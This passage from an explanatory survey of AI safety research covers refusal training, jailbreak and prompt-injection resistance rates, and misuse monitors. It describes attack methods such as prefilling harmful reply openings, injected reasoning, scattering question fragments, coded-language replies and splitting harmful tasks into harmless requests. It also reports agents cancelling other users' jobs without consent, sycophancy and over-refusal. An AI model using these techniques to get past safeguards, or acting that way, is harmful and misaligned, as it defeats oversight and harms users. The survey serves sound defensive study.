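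Botta and colleagues' checker runs while the generator writes, but a developer may later be able to remove it. In the coin example, training on the one accepted string would teach the generator to write zeros, so the checker would have nothing to reject. In the invoice problem, however, every new list requires a new search. Training may improve the assistant's guesses, but adding up the chosen invoices is still a quick way to catch the wrong ones.

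A checker is most worth using when a single error could do serious harm and the checker has an exact rule or facts that the generator lacks. A generator that learns from examples may still have mistakes to make, and in the safe-generation game it may never stop making them. A perfect checker can block these errors whenever they occur, but a learned checker can miss them, especially if it learned from the same examples as the generator.

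## How well does training instil behaviour that one exchange can show?

Refusing to explain how to build a bomb should be one of the easiest behaviours to train. A judge needs only the request and the reply to assess it, and the model needs no hidden facts to get it right. For such behaviours, training on individual replies was predicted to sharply reduce failures on ordinary requests, with no checker running.

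### Refusals in current models

To test how well training instils a behaviour, developers have to measure the model alone, because external filters produce some of the refusals that users see. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such measurements for Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI tested the model without the classifiers and other safeguards that surround it in use, to measure its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusal training.

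In a separate account of its safeguards, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreaks seeking help with cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Gaps like this can partly reflect how the testers chose the prompts. For the fixed set of jailbreaks in the system card, attacker models wrote prompts meant to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. Astra's high refusal rates on that set are better evidence of generalisation than the gap between models, because half of the prompts came from an attacker whose prompts OpenAI had kept out of training.

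Training has worked even better at teaching models which instructions take priority. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping an agent will obey them instead of its user. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks in OpenAI's tests, up from 96.23%, cutting failures to about one-eighteenth. It also resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override system or developer instructions.

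A persistent attacker may still succeed against a rate of 99.79%. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of working, an attacker who made 500 attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. One of OpenAI's jailbreak tests counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt in the attacker's budget. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, although the attackers were quite different from those used in training.

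A model could get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything, so the score means little without a count of needless refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, gave harmless replies to most single-turn harmful requests and had one of the lowest rates of needless refusal of any recent model.

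Progress has not been steady, however. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. When an earlier model, Fable 5, did worse on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic addressed the problem mostly with system prompt instructions rather than more training.

Anthropic supplements trained refusals with other safeguards for the most dangerous subjects. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has added safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. These allow Anthropic to offer Fable to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Such safeguards can raise false alarms. Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks in one outside test of long agent tasks, according to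 *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI.

These figures support the prediction that failure rates fall sharply with no checker running. They do not show which part of the training was responsible, because Astra differs from Sol in its pretraining data as well as in how OpenAI graded its behaviour. They also do not test the prediction that a grader that sees more than one exchange would add little, since neither company compares such a grader with one that sees a single exchange.

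### Teaching reasons as well as rules

A list of forbidden requests covers only the cases its writers thought of. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 therefore mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, so that the model can work out what to do when no rule covers a case. Anthropic worries that a narrow rule can teach the wrong lesson. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help when a user discusses emotions, even when this doesn't serve the user, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping. The constitution still absolutely prohibits a few high-stakes actions, such as helping someone build weapons capable of mass casualties.

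The constitution influences training mainly through data that Claude writes. Claude uses it to write material that teaches its contents, conversations in which its principles matter, and replies that follow those principles. Claude also uses it to rank possible replies. The written replies serve as examples to imitate, and the rankings can train a grader for reinforcement learning.

The best evidence for this approach comes from experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, in which transcripts that included the assistant's reasoning worked much better than those that showed only the right choice. Explanations seem to help a model apply what it learned to new cases. The constitution's own contribution to Claude's refusal rates is unknown, because Anthropic changes many other things between models.

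Judgement is hard to score, and training is easier when developers have a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic, looking for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. Some of these failures generally take more than one exchange to assess, so having a reliable measure may matter more for training than how much text it considers. But the result covers only the part of each failure that the researchers could measure.

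### When refusal was a few words deep

A low failure rate can depend on a fragile mechanism. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with their base models by measuring how much their next-token probabilities differed at each token of harmful answers. The differences were large for the first few tokens and small after that. Safety training had mostly taught the models to open with words such as "I cannot", and a refusal naturally follows from such an opening.

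An attacker who can write the start of the model's reply can skip the part that training changed. Starting Llama-2-7B-Chat's reply with five tokens of a harmful answer raised the share of harmful requests it completed from about zero to about 42%. Ordinary tests would have missed this weakness because they always let the model generate its own first words.

Qi and colleagues then trained the model on replies that start harmfully and turn into a refusal partway through. This lowered the success rate of the same attack to about 3%. The weakness therefore came from the training examples, and different examples could largely remove it.

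Models that write out their reasoning before answering give attackers another place to intervene. An attacker can put reasoning that favours compliance into the prompt, and the model may continue it. One set of these attacks, HCoT, succeeded every time against the three reasoning models in a study of whether safety training teaches a model to recognise harm at all.

### Refusing harm without recognising it

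In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three open DeepSeek-R1 models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, all of which began with little safety training. Each model answered prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, and an outside model labelled the answers safe or unsafe. The researchers then gave each model a list of safety rules, a prompt and an answer, and asked whether the answer was safe. They did this before and after standard safety training.

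The training made the models' own answers much safer but did not reliably improve their ability to judge answers. Zhang and colleagues measured this ability with F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. All three models scored lower after training on STAR-1, a set of safe answers with reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 48 to 32, when random guessing would have scored 62. Reinforcement learning with a safety reward slightly raised two models' scores and lowered the third's.

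This is compatible with the result by Kalai and colleagues that a generator with few errors must also be a good classifier. Their inequality allows an exception for models whose probabilities no longer match the training text, and refusing whole types of request changes those probabilities a lot. A model can avoid harmful answers by learning which prompts look suspicious, without learning what makes an answer harmful.

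Zhang and colleagues then trained the models only to judge answers, not to write them. They collected about 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and had each model write eight answers to every prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed the answers against the safety rules, explained any violation and gave a verdict. For each harmful prompt, the researchers kept one safe and one unsafe answer, and dropped the prompt if the model had not produced both. They used the resulting 6,000 or so examples to train the models to write the reviews. The models' own answers still became safer. The table shows the results for the 14-billion-parameter model.

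| Test | Before safety training | Trained on safe answers (STAR-1) | Trained only to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging answers (F1, higher is better) | 71.1 | 53.9 | 89.3 |
| Harmful answers to plain requests (StrongREJECT) | 41.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Harmful answers to WildJailbreak | 44.4% | 18.4% | 6.8% |
| Harmful answers to Fortress, another jailbreak set | 52.6% | 28.2% | 19.2% |
| Harmful answers to HCoT | 100% | 100% | 90% |
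| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 95.6% | 94.0% | 98.0% |

The Fortress result is the better test of generalisation, because about half of the training prompts came from WildJailbreak. The two smaller models showed the same pattern on jailbreaks, but on plain harmful requests they did slightly worse than when trained on safe answers. Learning to judge therefore helped most when the harmful request was disguised.

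The high F1 score partly measures agreement with Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote the reviews used in training and also supplied the labels for this test. The figures for harmful answers don't have this problem, since a different model, Llama Guard 3, judged them.

The explanations mattered more than the verdicts. When Zhang and colleagues removed the explanations from the training examples, the share of harmful answers to Fortress rose from 19.2% to 46.8%, close to the level before any training. Removing the verdicts barely changed the figure. Kutasov and colleagues got a similar result, although they trained their model to act well rather than to judge.

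The results also depended on which model wrote the answers used in training. The researchers swapped the training examples of the two smaller models, so that each learned to judge answers written by the other. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's share of harmful answers to WildJailbreak from 13.6% to 19.6%. A model seems to learn more from reviews of mistakes it would make itself.

The models may have given safer answers because they began to check themselves. GPT-4o was used to look for such checks in the written reasoning of the 14-billion-parameter model under attack, and found them in 16% of cases before training and 50% afterwards. Nearly every answer that followed a check was safe. But the figures imply that the safe share also rose among answers with no visible check, from about 17% to 58%, so written self-checks explain only part of the improvement. The model may have checked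 some answers without writing it down, or training may have changed the answers it tended to produce in the first place.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated Qi and colleagues' measurement. After being trained to judge, the model assigned probabilities that differed more from the base model's throughout a harmful answer, not just at its start. This is consistent with a deeper change, but a larger difference doesn't by itself show that the model understands harm.

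Reinforcement learning increased the benefit of first learning to judge. The researchers gave the differently trained versions of each model the same further training, which rewarded safe answers and penalised refusals of harmless requests. The HCoT attack then succeeded 62% of the time against the 14-billion-parameter model that had first learned to judge, and 98% of the time against the one that had first learned from safe answers. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 38% and 78%.

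Most of this evidence supports the prediction about single exchanges. The researchers graded one exchange at a time, and the improvement extended to unfamiliar jailbreaks and lasted with no checker running. But an attack that works 38% or 62% of the time is a serious weakness. Results for small models with little initial safety training also may not carry over to models like Astra.

### What clean tests can establish

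Suppose that a model has passed every refusal test so far. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, explain why this does not prove that it is safe. Their definition of a safe program is:

∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s)

The safety claim is that program P never produces a violation, whatever its input and however many steps it runs. Logicians call this a Π₁ statement, meaning a claim about all cases in which each case can be checked. One violation refutes it, but passed tests can't prove it unless they cover every case. The opposite statement, that a violation exists, is Σ₁ and takes only one example to prove, so an attacker has to find just one of the violations that a defender must rule out.

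Kang and Kim write about programs and sandboxes, but their reasoning also applies to refusals. In that case, P is the model, x is the prompt together with the random draws that select each token, and a violation is a reply that a fixed judge classifies as harmful. They also prove that better attackers do not remove the problem, because any automatic tester that stops after a set budget will report "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs, however it chooses its tests.

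Testing a real model on every possible prompt is impractical, even though a maximum prompt length makes the number of prompts finite. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length, and that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens.

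A proof can cover every input without listing them. According to Kang and Kim, it usually identifies a property that holds at the start, remains true after every step and rules out a violation. But the claim that a language model "never writes a harmful reply" is normally false, because training leaves every reply possible. It is more useful to ask how small the probability of a harmful reply is, which tests can help to answer.

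Suppose a developer draws 10,000 prompts at random from real use and the model handles all of them correctly. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.0003. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the model fails at most about 3 times in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce about 30,000 failures. The true number could be much lower, but 10,000 tests are too few to establish that. The developer would need about three million tests without a failure to be equally confident that the rate is at most one in a million.

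The calculation also assumes that later use resembles the tests. Suppose that 1% of real prompts are jailbreaks, that the model fails on 8.5% of those, and that the tests contained none. In 100 million uses, the jailbreaks alone would cause 85,000 failures, nearly three times the limit the tests seemed to establish. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test would break the same assumption. In a September update to the Astra system card, OpenAI warned that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

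### Bounding the risk of one prompt

Testing a prompt a few times reveals only a few of the model's possible replies. BEAVER, a program described by Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), works through the possible replies in order of probability. At each step, it takes the most probable piece of text it has not yet processed. If the text is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. If the text is a complete reply, a fixed judge labels it acceptable or not.

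The totals give a range that is certain to contain the true probability of an acceptable reply. Suppose BEAVER has found acceptable replies with a combined probability of 0.90 and unacceptable ones with a total of 0.04. The remaining 0.06 is unsettled, so the true probability must be between 0.90 and 0.96. More computation narrows the range, and it is valid whenever the program stops.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models on 300 prompts for each of three tasks, and called a prompt risky if the chance of an unacceptable reply was above 10%. On toxic language, BEAVER showed that 279 prompts were risky and 1 was safe for Llama-3.3-70B. For Qwen3-4B, it showed that 54 were risky and 142 were safe. Across the five models, it identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as random sampling, with less than a quarter of the computation. Verifying a prompt took about two minutes.

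BEAVER can also test whether a reasoning model's answer follows from its reasoning. When two reasoning models decided in their reasoning to refuse a toxic request, their answers were rarely risky. But when they drafted secure code in their reasoning, the final answer was risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. A judge who read only the reasoning would have missed those failures. They also make a model's visible self-checks weaker evidence that its answer is safe.

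The method is far from able to certify a modern assistant. It needs the model's token probabilities, which outsiders usually cannot get for closed models. The replies in these tests were also at most 32 tokens long, and the number of possible replies grows quickly with length. Even for these short replies, the average range for Qwen3-4B on toxic language was 0.68 to 0.91, which is much too wide to detect a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. The guarantee also depends on the judge, so a harmful reply that the judge accepts counts as safe.

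A result for one prompt does not cover a rewording of it. To cover many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues randomly sampled 300 combinations of a request for private email addresses and a system prompt written to encourage leaks. They concluded with 95% confidence that, for every model, at least 42% of the combinations were risky. That figure applies only to combinations like the ones they sampled, just as 10,000 clean tests are evidence only about use that resembles the tests.

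## What happens when harm is spread over many steps, accounts or agents?

BEAVER and the refusal tests assess one prompt and its reply. Someone who wants harmful help can spread the harm out so that no single message, session or account shows it. A judge that sees only a small part of the activity should then miss the harm, and improving its judgement should not help much. Most of the evidence supports this prediction, but some judges with this limited view did surprisingly well, and some teams of agents failed even though they had every fact they needed.

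### Reading both halves of an exchange

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are checkers trained on synthetic examples, generated from written rules, to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the first version, one classifier read the user's prompt and another read the model's reply without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two ways around this pair. Some attackers scattered fragments of a harmful question through a long, harmless prompt. Others got the model to answer in coded language, which looks innocent without the prompt that sets up the code.

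Such attacks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. The researchers worry about this difference because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy even less.

The researchers replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then assesses the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it, with the prompt still in context. They used the existing prompt classifier for this, without special training. Any improvement therefore came from processing the prompt and reply together, or from the classifier's size, since the old reply classifier was a smaller model.

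Human testers then tried to get harmful answers to eight target questions. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unguarded model. Testers found 13 such attacks on the old pair in 695,000 attempts, and 2 on the exchange classifier in 226,000. The second rate is about half the first, but with so few attacks, the exchange classifier would do this well about a quarter of the time even if the two systems were equally strong. Attacks that worked on all eight questions also took longer to find against the exchange classifier. Testers found four against the old pair, which took an average of 27 hours each, and one against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours.

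The exchange classifier took 50% more computation to run than the pair, so the researchers built a cascade, in which a classifier that needs less computation checks every exchange first and passes on only the suspicious ones. False alarms at the first stage use some extra computation but do not cause refusals, so developers can make that stage very sensitive. In the final version, the first stage is a probe on the model's own activations, which escalates about 5.5% of traffic. A classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then scores those exchanges, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores.

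| System | Computing cost, relative to the old pair | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no attack that worked on all eight questions. But who does the testing matters, because experts outside the bug bounty programme found an attack of that kind on the cascade of two classifiers when nobody in the programme did.

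Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as 87% lower than the 0.38% it reported for its first classifiers in 2025. The final rate is about a third lower than the rate for the old pair of classifiers in the newer study.

### Splitting a task into harmless requests

An exchange classifier still reads only one conversation, and an attacker can request each part of a job in a separate conversation. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a benchmark that measures how well this works. It contains 253 harmful tasks, such as stealing data or tampering with audit records, for agents that can use databases, code repositories, chat and cloud storage. The tasks come from 101 handwritten plans of interdependent steps, so no single step achieves the goal. A language model then turned each task into three to nine requests, six on average, worded to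 hide the purpose.

The researchers checked that the requests looked harmless by showing each one separately to three guard models that had not helped write them. The guards labelled 96.5% to 97.3% of the requests harmless. In a sample of 150 requests, people agreed with the guards' labels at least 94% of the time. If a guard had an independent 3% chance of flagging each request, it would flag at least one request in only about 17% of six-part tasks.

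The researchers then tested seven agents. When given a whole task at once, six of them refused 88% to 96% of the time and almost never completed the task. When the same six received the task as separate requests, with the conversation cleared in between, they refused part of only 6% to 17% of tasks and fully completed 43% to 68%. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused 24% of whole tasks and 2% of split ones. Most failures on split tasks were due to the agent's mistakes, and refusals accounted for at most 32%.

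The results fit the prediction, but Kothamasu and colleagues designed the requests to look harmless, so the benchmark cannot show how many real crimes could be split into harmless-looking steps. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the split version has milder wording and removes the agent's history. Testing a split version that keeps the history would show how much each change contributes. Without the history, the reliability ceiling applies, and training cannot restore a purpose that the request does not reveal. However, earlier steps had left behind changed files and records, which a suspicious agent could have inspected.

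In one control, a small model with its safety training removed refused none of the whole tasks but failed to complete any of them. So splitting a task helps an attacker only because the agents able to carry it out would refuse the whole task.

### When should the alarm sound?

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, kept all the parts of a split task in one conversation and measured when a monitor noticed the harm. They define a "harm window" that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful (E) and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall goal (O). If t is the message at which the monitor raises its first alarm, the monitor gets credit only if:

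E ≤ t ≤ O

In one example, an agent helps with an email fraud. It commits to sending a deceptive email at message 25 and passes on the stolen data at message 68. An alarm at message 71 is too late, because nobody can recall the data. At message 1, the agent has done nothing wrong yet and the user may have an innocent purpose, so a monitor that stopped sessions then would interrupt many honest users, and a human reviewer would find nothing to confirm the suspicion.

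Pramod and colleagues allowed each monitor to raise alarms in at most 10% of harmless sessions. The table shows how four monitors, all using the open model Gemma 4 26B, did on the split tasks.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Harmful sessions flagged | First alarm inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 78% | 33% |
| The session so far | The purpose of the requests together | 96% | 17% |
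| The session so far | The agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes extracted from the session so far | The quoted passages | 93% | 50% |

The monitor that read one message at a time did much better than a strong form of the prediction would allow. Given one harmful and one harmless session, it scored the harmful one higher about 90% of the time, compared with 96% for the best monitor that read everything. One likely reason is that it read the agent's actions, not the user's requests. The agent had access to the whole conversation and had to take the harmful action at some point. A wider view still cut the share of missed harmful sessions from 22% to between 4% and 7%.

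The timing results depended more on what the monitor judged than on how much it read. The monitor that judged the combined purpose of the requests flagged the most sessions, but its first alarm was usually too early. It often came just one message early, because the monitor flagged the user's request right before the agent agreed to it. Few developers would mind that, and once Pramod and colleagues adjusted for it, this monitor did about as well as the one that judged actions. Other early alarms came during preparatory steps, and one of the 21 the researchers inspected had nothing harmful before it.

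On prompt injection, the same monitor did no better than chance, while the monitor that read the session and judged the agent's action was right 98.5% of the time. The harmless sessions in this test also contained malicious instructions, which the agent ignored, so a monitor that reacts to alarming text cannot tell them from the harmful ones. Most of the monitors that judged actions still raised false alarms in 28% to 48% of sessions where the agent refused at the moment the window would have opened.

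The timing scores are rough because a language model decided where each window opened on the split tasks, and a second model chose exactly the same message in only 27 of the 40 sessions both labelled. Gemma also wrote all the agents' messages, so real agents may reveal more or less about what they are doing.

### Connecting distant events

Even a monitor that has access to the whole session must connect events that are far apart. Alamdari and colleagues tested this with artificial logs. Each line described a random animal, shape, colour and number, so models could not use knowledge of the world to guess what came next. In the simplest test, they had to decide whether one event had occurred and another had followed later. Smaller models became less accurate once the events were about ten steps apart, and did little better than chance as the gap grew. Frontier models could handle gaps of up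 to 1,000 steps, but they too were less accurate when the rule was more complex. Accuracy also fell when models were asked about several rules at once, up to 20.

The researchers then used logs from agents that delivered packages, cooked meals or ran science experiments in simulated worlds. Some language models judged these logs directly. Others only labelled the events, and software applied the rules with exact logic. Small models that labelled events did at least as well as the largest models that judged alone. Giving the judges a perfect list of events did not reliably help them, which means that much of their difficulty was in reasoning about the order of events rather than recognising them. A stored record can therefore help even a judge that can see the whole log.

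This method needs a rule that someone can write as a formula, such as "deliver package 1 before package 3". A rule like "never help assemble a fraud" is hard to write that way.

Alamdari and colleagues also used their monitor to prevent violations. It sampled what the agent might do over the next three steps and intervened if a violation looked likely. It could remind the agent of the rule, choose among several alternative outputs, or have a model pick the next action based only on the rules. At least one of these methods reduced violations for every model in every environment, without significantly hurting the agent's work. The agents had received the rules at every step, so in this case the monitor made up for their failures to follow them.

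### Patterns across accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a case in which reading whole sessions would not have been enough. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 exchanges per account.

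A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which plenty of ordinary customers also want. The pattern became clear only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill. Anthropic linked the accounts through network addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their platforms.

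Claude had none of this information when it answered. If it had refused such prompts, it would also have refused honest analysts, as the prediction about separate checkers implies. Anthropic is both the accuser and the injured party, but the argument about evidence does not depend on who ran the accounts. The company is also developing safeguards inside the model that would make its answers less useful for distillation, so the generator may still help.

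An attacker can also deliberately hide the larger plan from the model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes an operation in which the attackers' software tracked the progress of the attack and combined results from several sessions, while Claude received specific technical tasks. The attackers held the stored state that a judge would have needed.

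Sometimes the missing evidence is elsewhere on the same platform. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that had ChatGPT write social media posts in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. A single post could be fiction or marketing. But the operators also uploaded a separate report that set out their plans to influence public opinion and create accounts that would escape detection.

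In other cases, people have to infer the connection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several groups of cybercriminals that seemed unrelated, each with its own tools and ways of working. Analysts compared their methods and aims and concluded that the groups belonged to one operation.

Even a developer that monitors all its accounts may see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work. Anthropic therefore shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers. All these reports cover only operations that the developers found, so they don't show how many went unnoticed.

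### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Harm can be spread over several agents even without an attacker. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of nine agents that ran on the same model and were given the same jobs. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

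No program can meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents' instructions included both goals, so they had to choose which one to give up.

The team's manager divided the program into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases the team's program caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two other models. On a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even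 from tests of the same team on another job.

These teams shared a workspace, and any agent could have run the finished program on the patient data. This differs from the assumption behind the earlier table of 12 behaviours, which put harm caused jointly by several agents under shared stored state on the basis that no agent can see what the others do. Teams running Mythos Preview ran the program on the data less often than single agents did. They also discovered harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present.

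Averaged over the five models, the single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the teams. When the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points. This is good evidence for their explanation, but not proof. The language model that looked for these behaviours in the transcripts was told how each run ended, which could have influenced its labels. On the news task, the link was consistent for only one model.

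Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some teams a little. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one of the coders safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of single agents. On the news task, it nearly did so, except that teams using Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind.

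The remedy is to change how the team is organised. The safety lead belongs to the team and runs on the same model as its colleagues, so it is barely an external checker. The reviewers could only approve work or request changes, while the lead was responsible for the finished product and could fix it. In a third set of tasks, where agents wrote consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the scores of Opus 4.1 teams above those of a single agent.

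### Agents that work for different people

The agents in those teams had a common goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each serve a different user and have to share something scarce. Their 77 scenarios involve researchers with a shared computing budget, patients who need appointments at a full clinic, groups placing a joint order or booking, and programmers trying to merge code before a deadline. The study compared teams of such agents with a coordinator, a single agent that serves all the users.

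The teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator used the computing budget to achieve 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for the team and 7% for a team whose agents could not communicate. Agents in larger teams were also more passive. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16.

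Missing information explains only some of the failures. In the hardest clinic scenarios, the facts that made a patient's case urgent arrived over several calls. The Opus 5 team handled 70% of these cases successfully and the coordinator 85%. Yet in 80% of the cases the team missed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. The researchers then told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, this raised the team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

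Information mattered more in the joint orders and bookings. One user would make a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. Someone sent this request to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of the completed team sessions, but the agent had it in context when it placed the order in only 47% to 67%. The researchers added a software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, then reran sessions that had failed. With Opus 5, the final order reflected the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without changes. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference, at 47%.

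The software check made sure that a fact reached the generator before the generator acted, but did not judge whether the order was right. This remedy follows from the prediction about stored state. A team lead did help with the computing budget, where the main problem was that nobody set priorities. The right remedy therefore depends on what is missing, such as a fact or someone to set priorities.

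Judging a group of agents as a whole can also hide harm to one person. When sharing the computing budget, agents built on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without those users' consent about four to seven times per session. Opus 5 agents never did. Sessions with this interference usually achieved more in total than other sessions of the same scenario, so a grader that scored only the group's result would tend to reward the interference.

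### Learning from whole exchanges

Training on whole trajectories might reduce the need for these wider checks, but the closest evidence concerns a checker and not a generator. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on labels that apply to a whole exchange, although in use it has to score a reply before the reply is finished. This creates a problem when two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for the shared opening towards a 50% chance of harm. The researchers avoided this by giving some tokens more weight than others:

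loss = Σₜ wₜ · error(y, zₜ), where wₜ is proportional to exp(zₜ)

Here y is the label for the whole exchange, and zₜ is the probe's score at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens. A higher score means a higher estimated likelihood of harm. Within one exchange, a token with a score of 3 gets about 400 times as much weight as a token with a score of −3. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange therefore has almost no effect on the loss. If any part of a harmless exchange gets a high score, the effect on the loss is large, which is appropriate because a single false alarm can stop a reply.

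The probe let through roughly 1.4% of attacks in a set of about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attackers, almost matching the classifier built on Haiku 4.5. It did worse without the weighting and the averaging. A checker trained on labels for whole exchanges can therefore recognise harm while a reply is still in progress.

None of these experiments trained a generator on whole trajectories, so we don't yet know how far that would narrow the gap. Such training is most likely to help where the generator already has the evidence. In the split tasks that Pramod and colleagues studied, the agent had access to the same conversation as the monitors that flagged at least 93% of harmful sessions. Training also looks promising for the agent teams, because new instructions and roles alone often changed their behaviour, and a grader could score the finished product instead of each agent's share. It would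 do little against requests sent in separate conversations or through thousands of accounts.

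## Can training instil properties that show only when runs are compared?

The office assistant breaks rule D, on treating like applicants alike, if it rejects Maria but invites Martin to an interview when their files are identical. Either letter could look blameless on its own. Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, can be just as hard to spot in a single answer. Suppose a user thinks an unclear clause lets them cancel a contract in March and asks whether that's right. The assistant agrees, which may be a fair reading. If it also agrees with a user who thinks the earliest date is June, its answer depends on the user and not on the contract.

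Both rules are 2-safety properties, meaning that two runs are enough to prove a violation. In words:

- If two applications differ only in the applicant's name, the assistant must reach the same decision on both.
- If two questions differ only in the opinion the user expresses, the assistant must give the same answer on the facts.

A language model can break these conditions by chance alone, so researchers compare rates. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) measures sycophancy by how much more often a model gives a particular answer when the prompt nudges it that way:

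BRR = P(nudged | biased) − P(nudged | clean)

If a model picks a certain wrong answer 12% of the time unprompted and 40% of the time after the user suggests it, the score is the difference, 28 percentage points. Estimating this score requires many runs of each kind.

The conditions don't guarantee good answers, since a model that gives everyone the same wrong answer meets them. This is one reason to measure accuracy separately, as the same paper does with a standard set of exam questions.

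### Training on pairs

A developer can use the same comparison to train the model. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a method in which the model first answers a clean prompt, such as a question with no opinion attached. The trainers then add a cue to the prompt, such as the user's mistaken view, and train the model to give the same answer it gave without the cue. A variant trains the model to have similar activations on both prompts. The target answers must come from the model being trained, so the trainers generate new ones before training starts.

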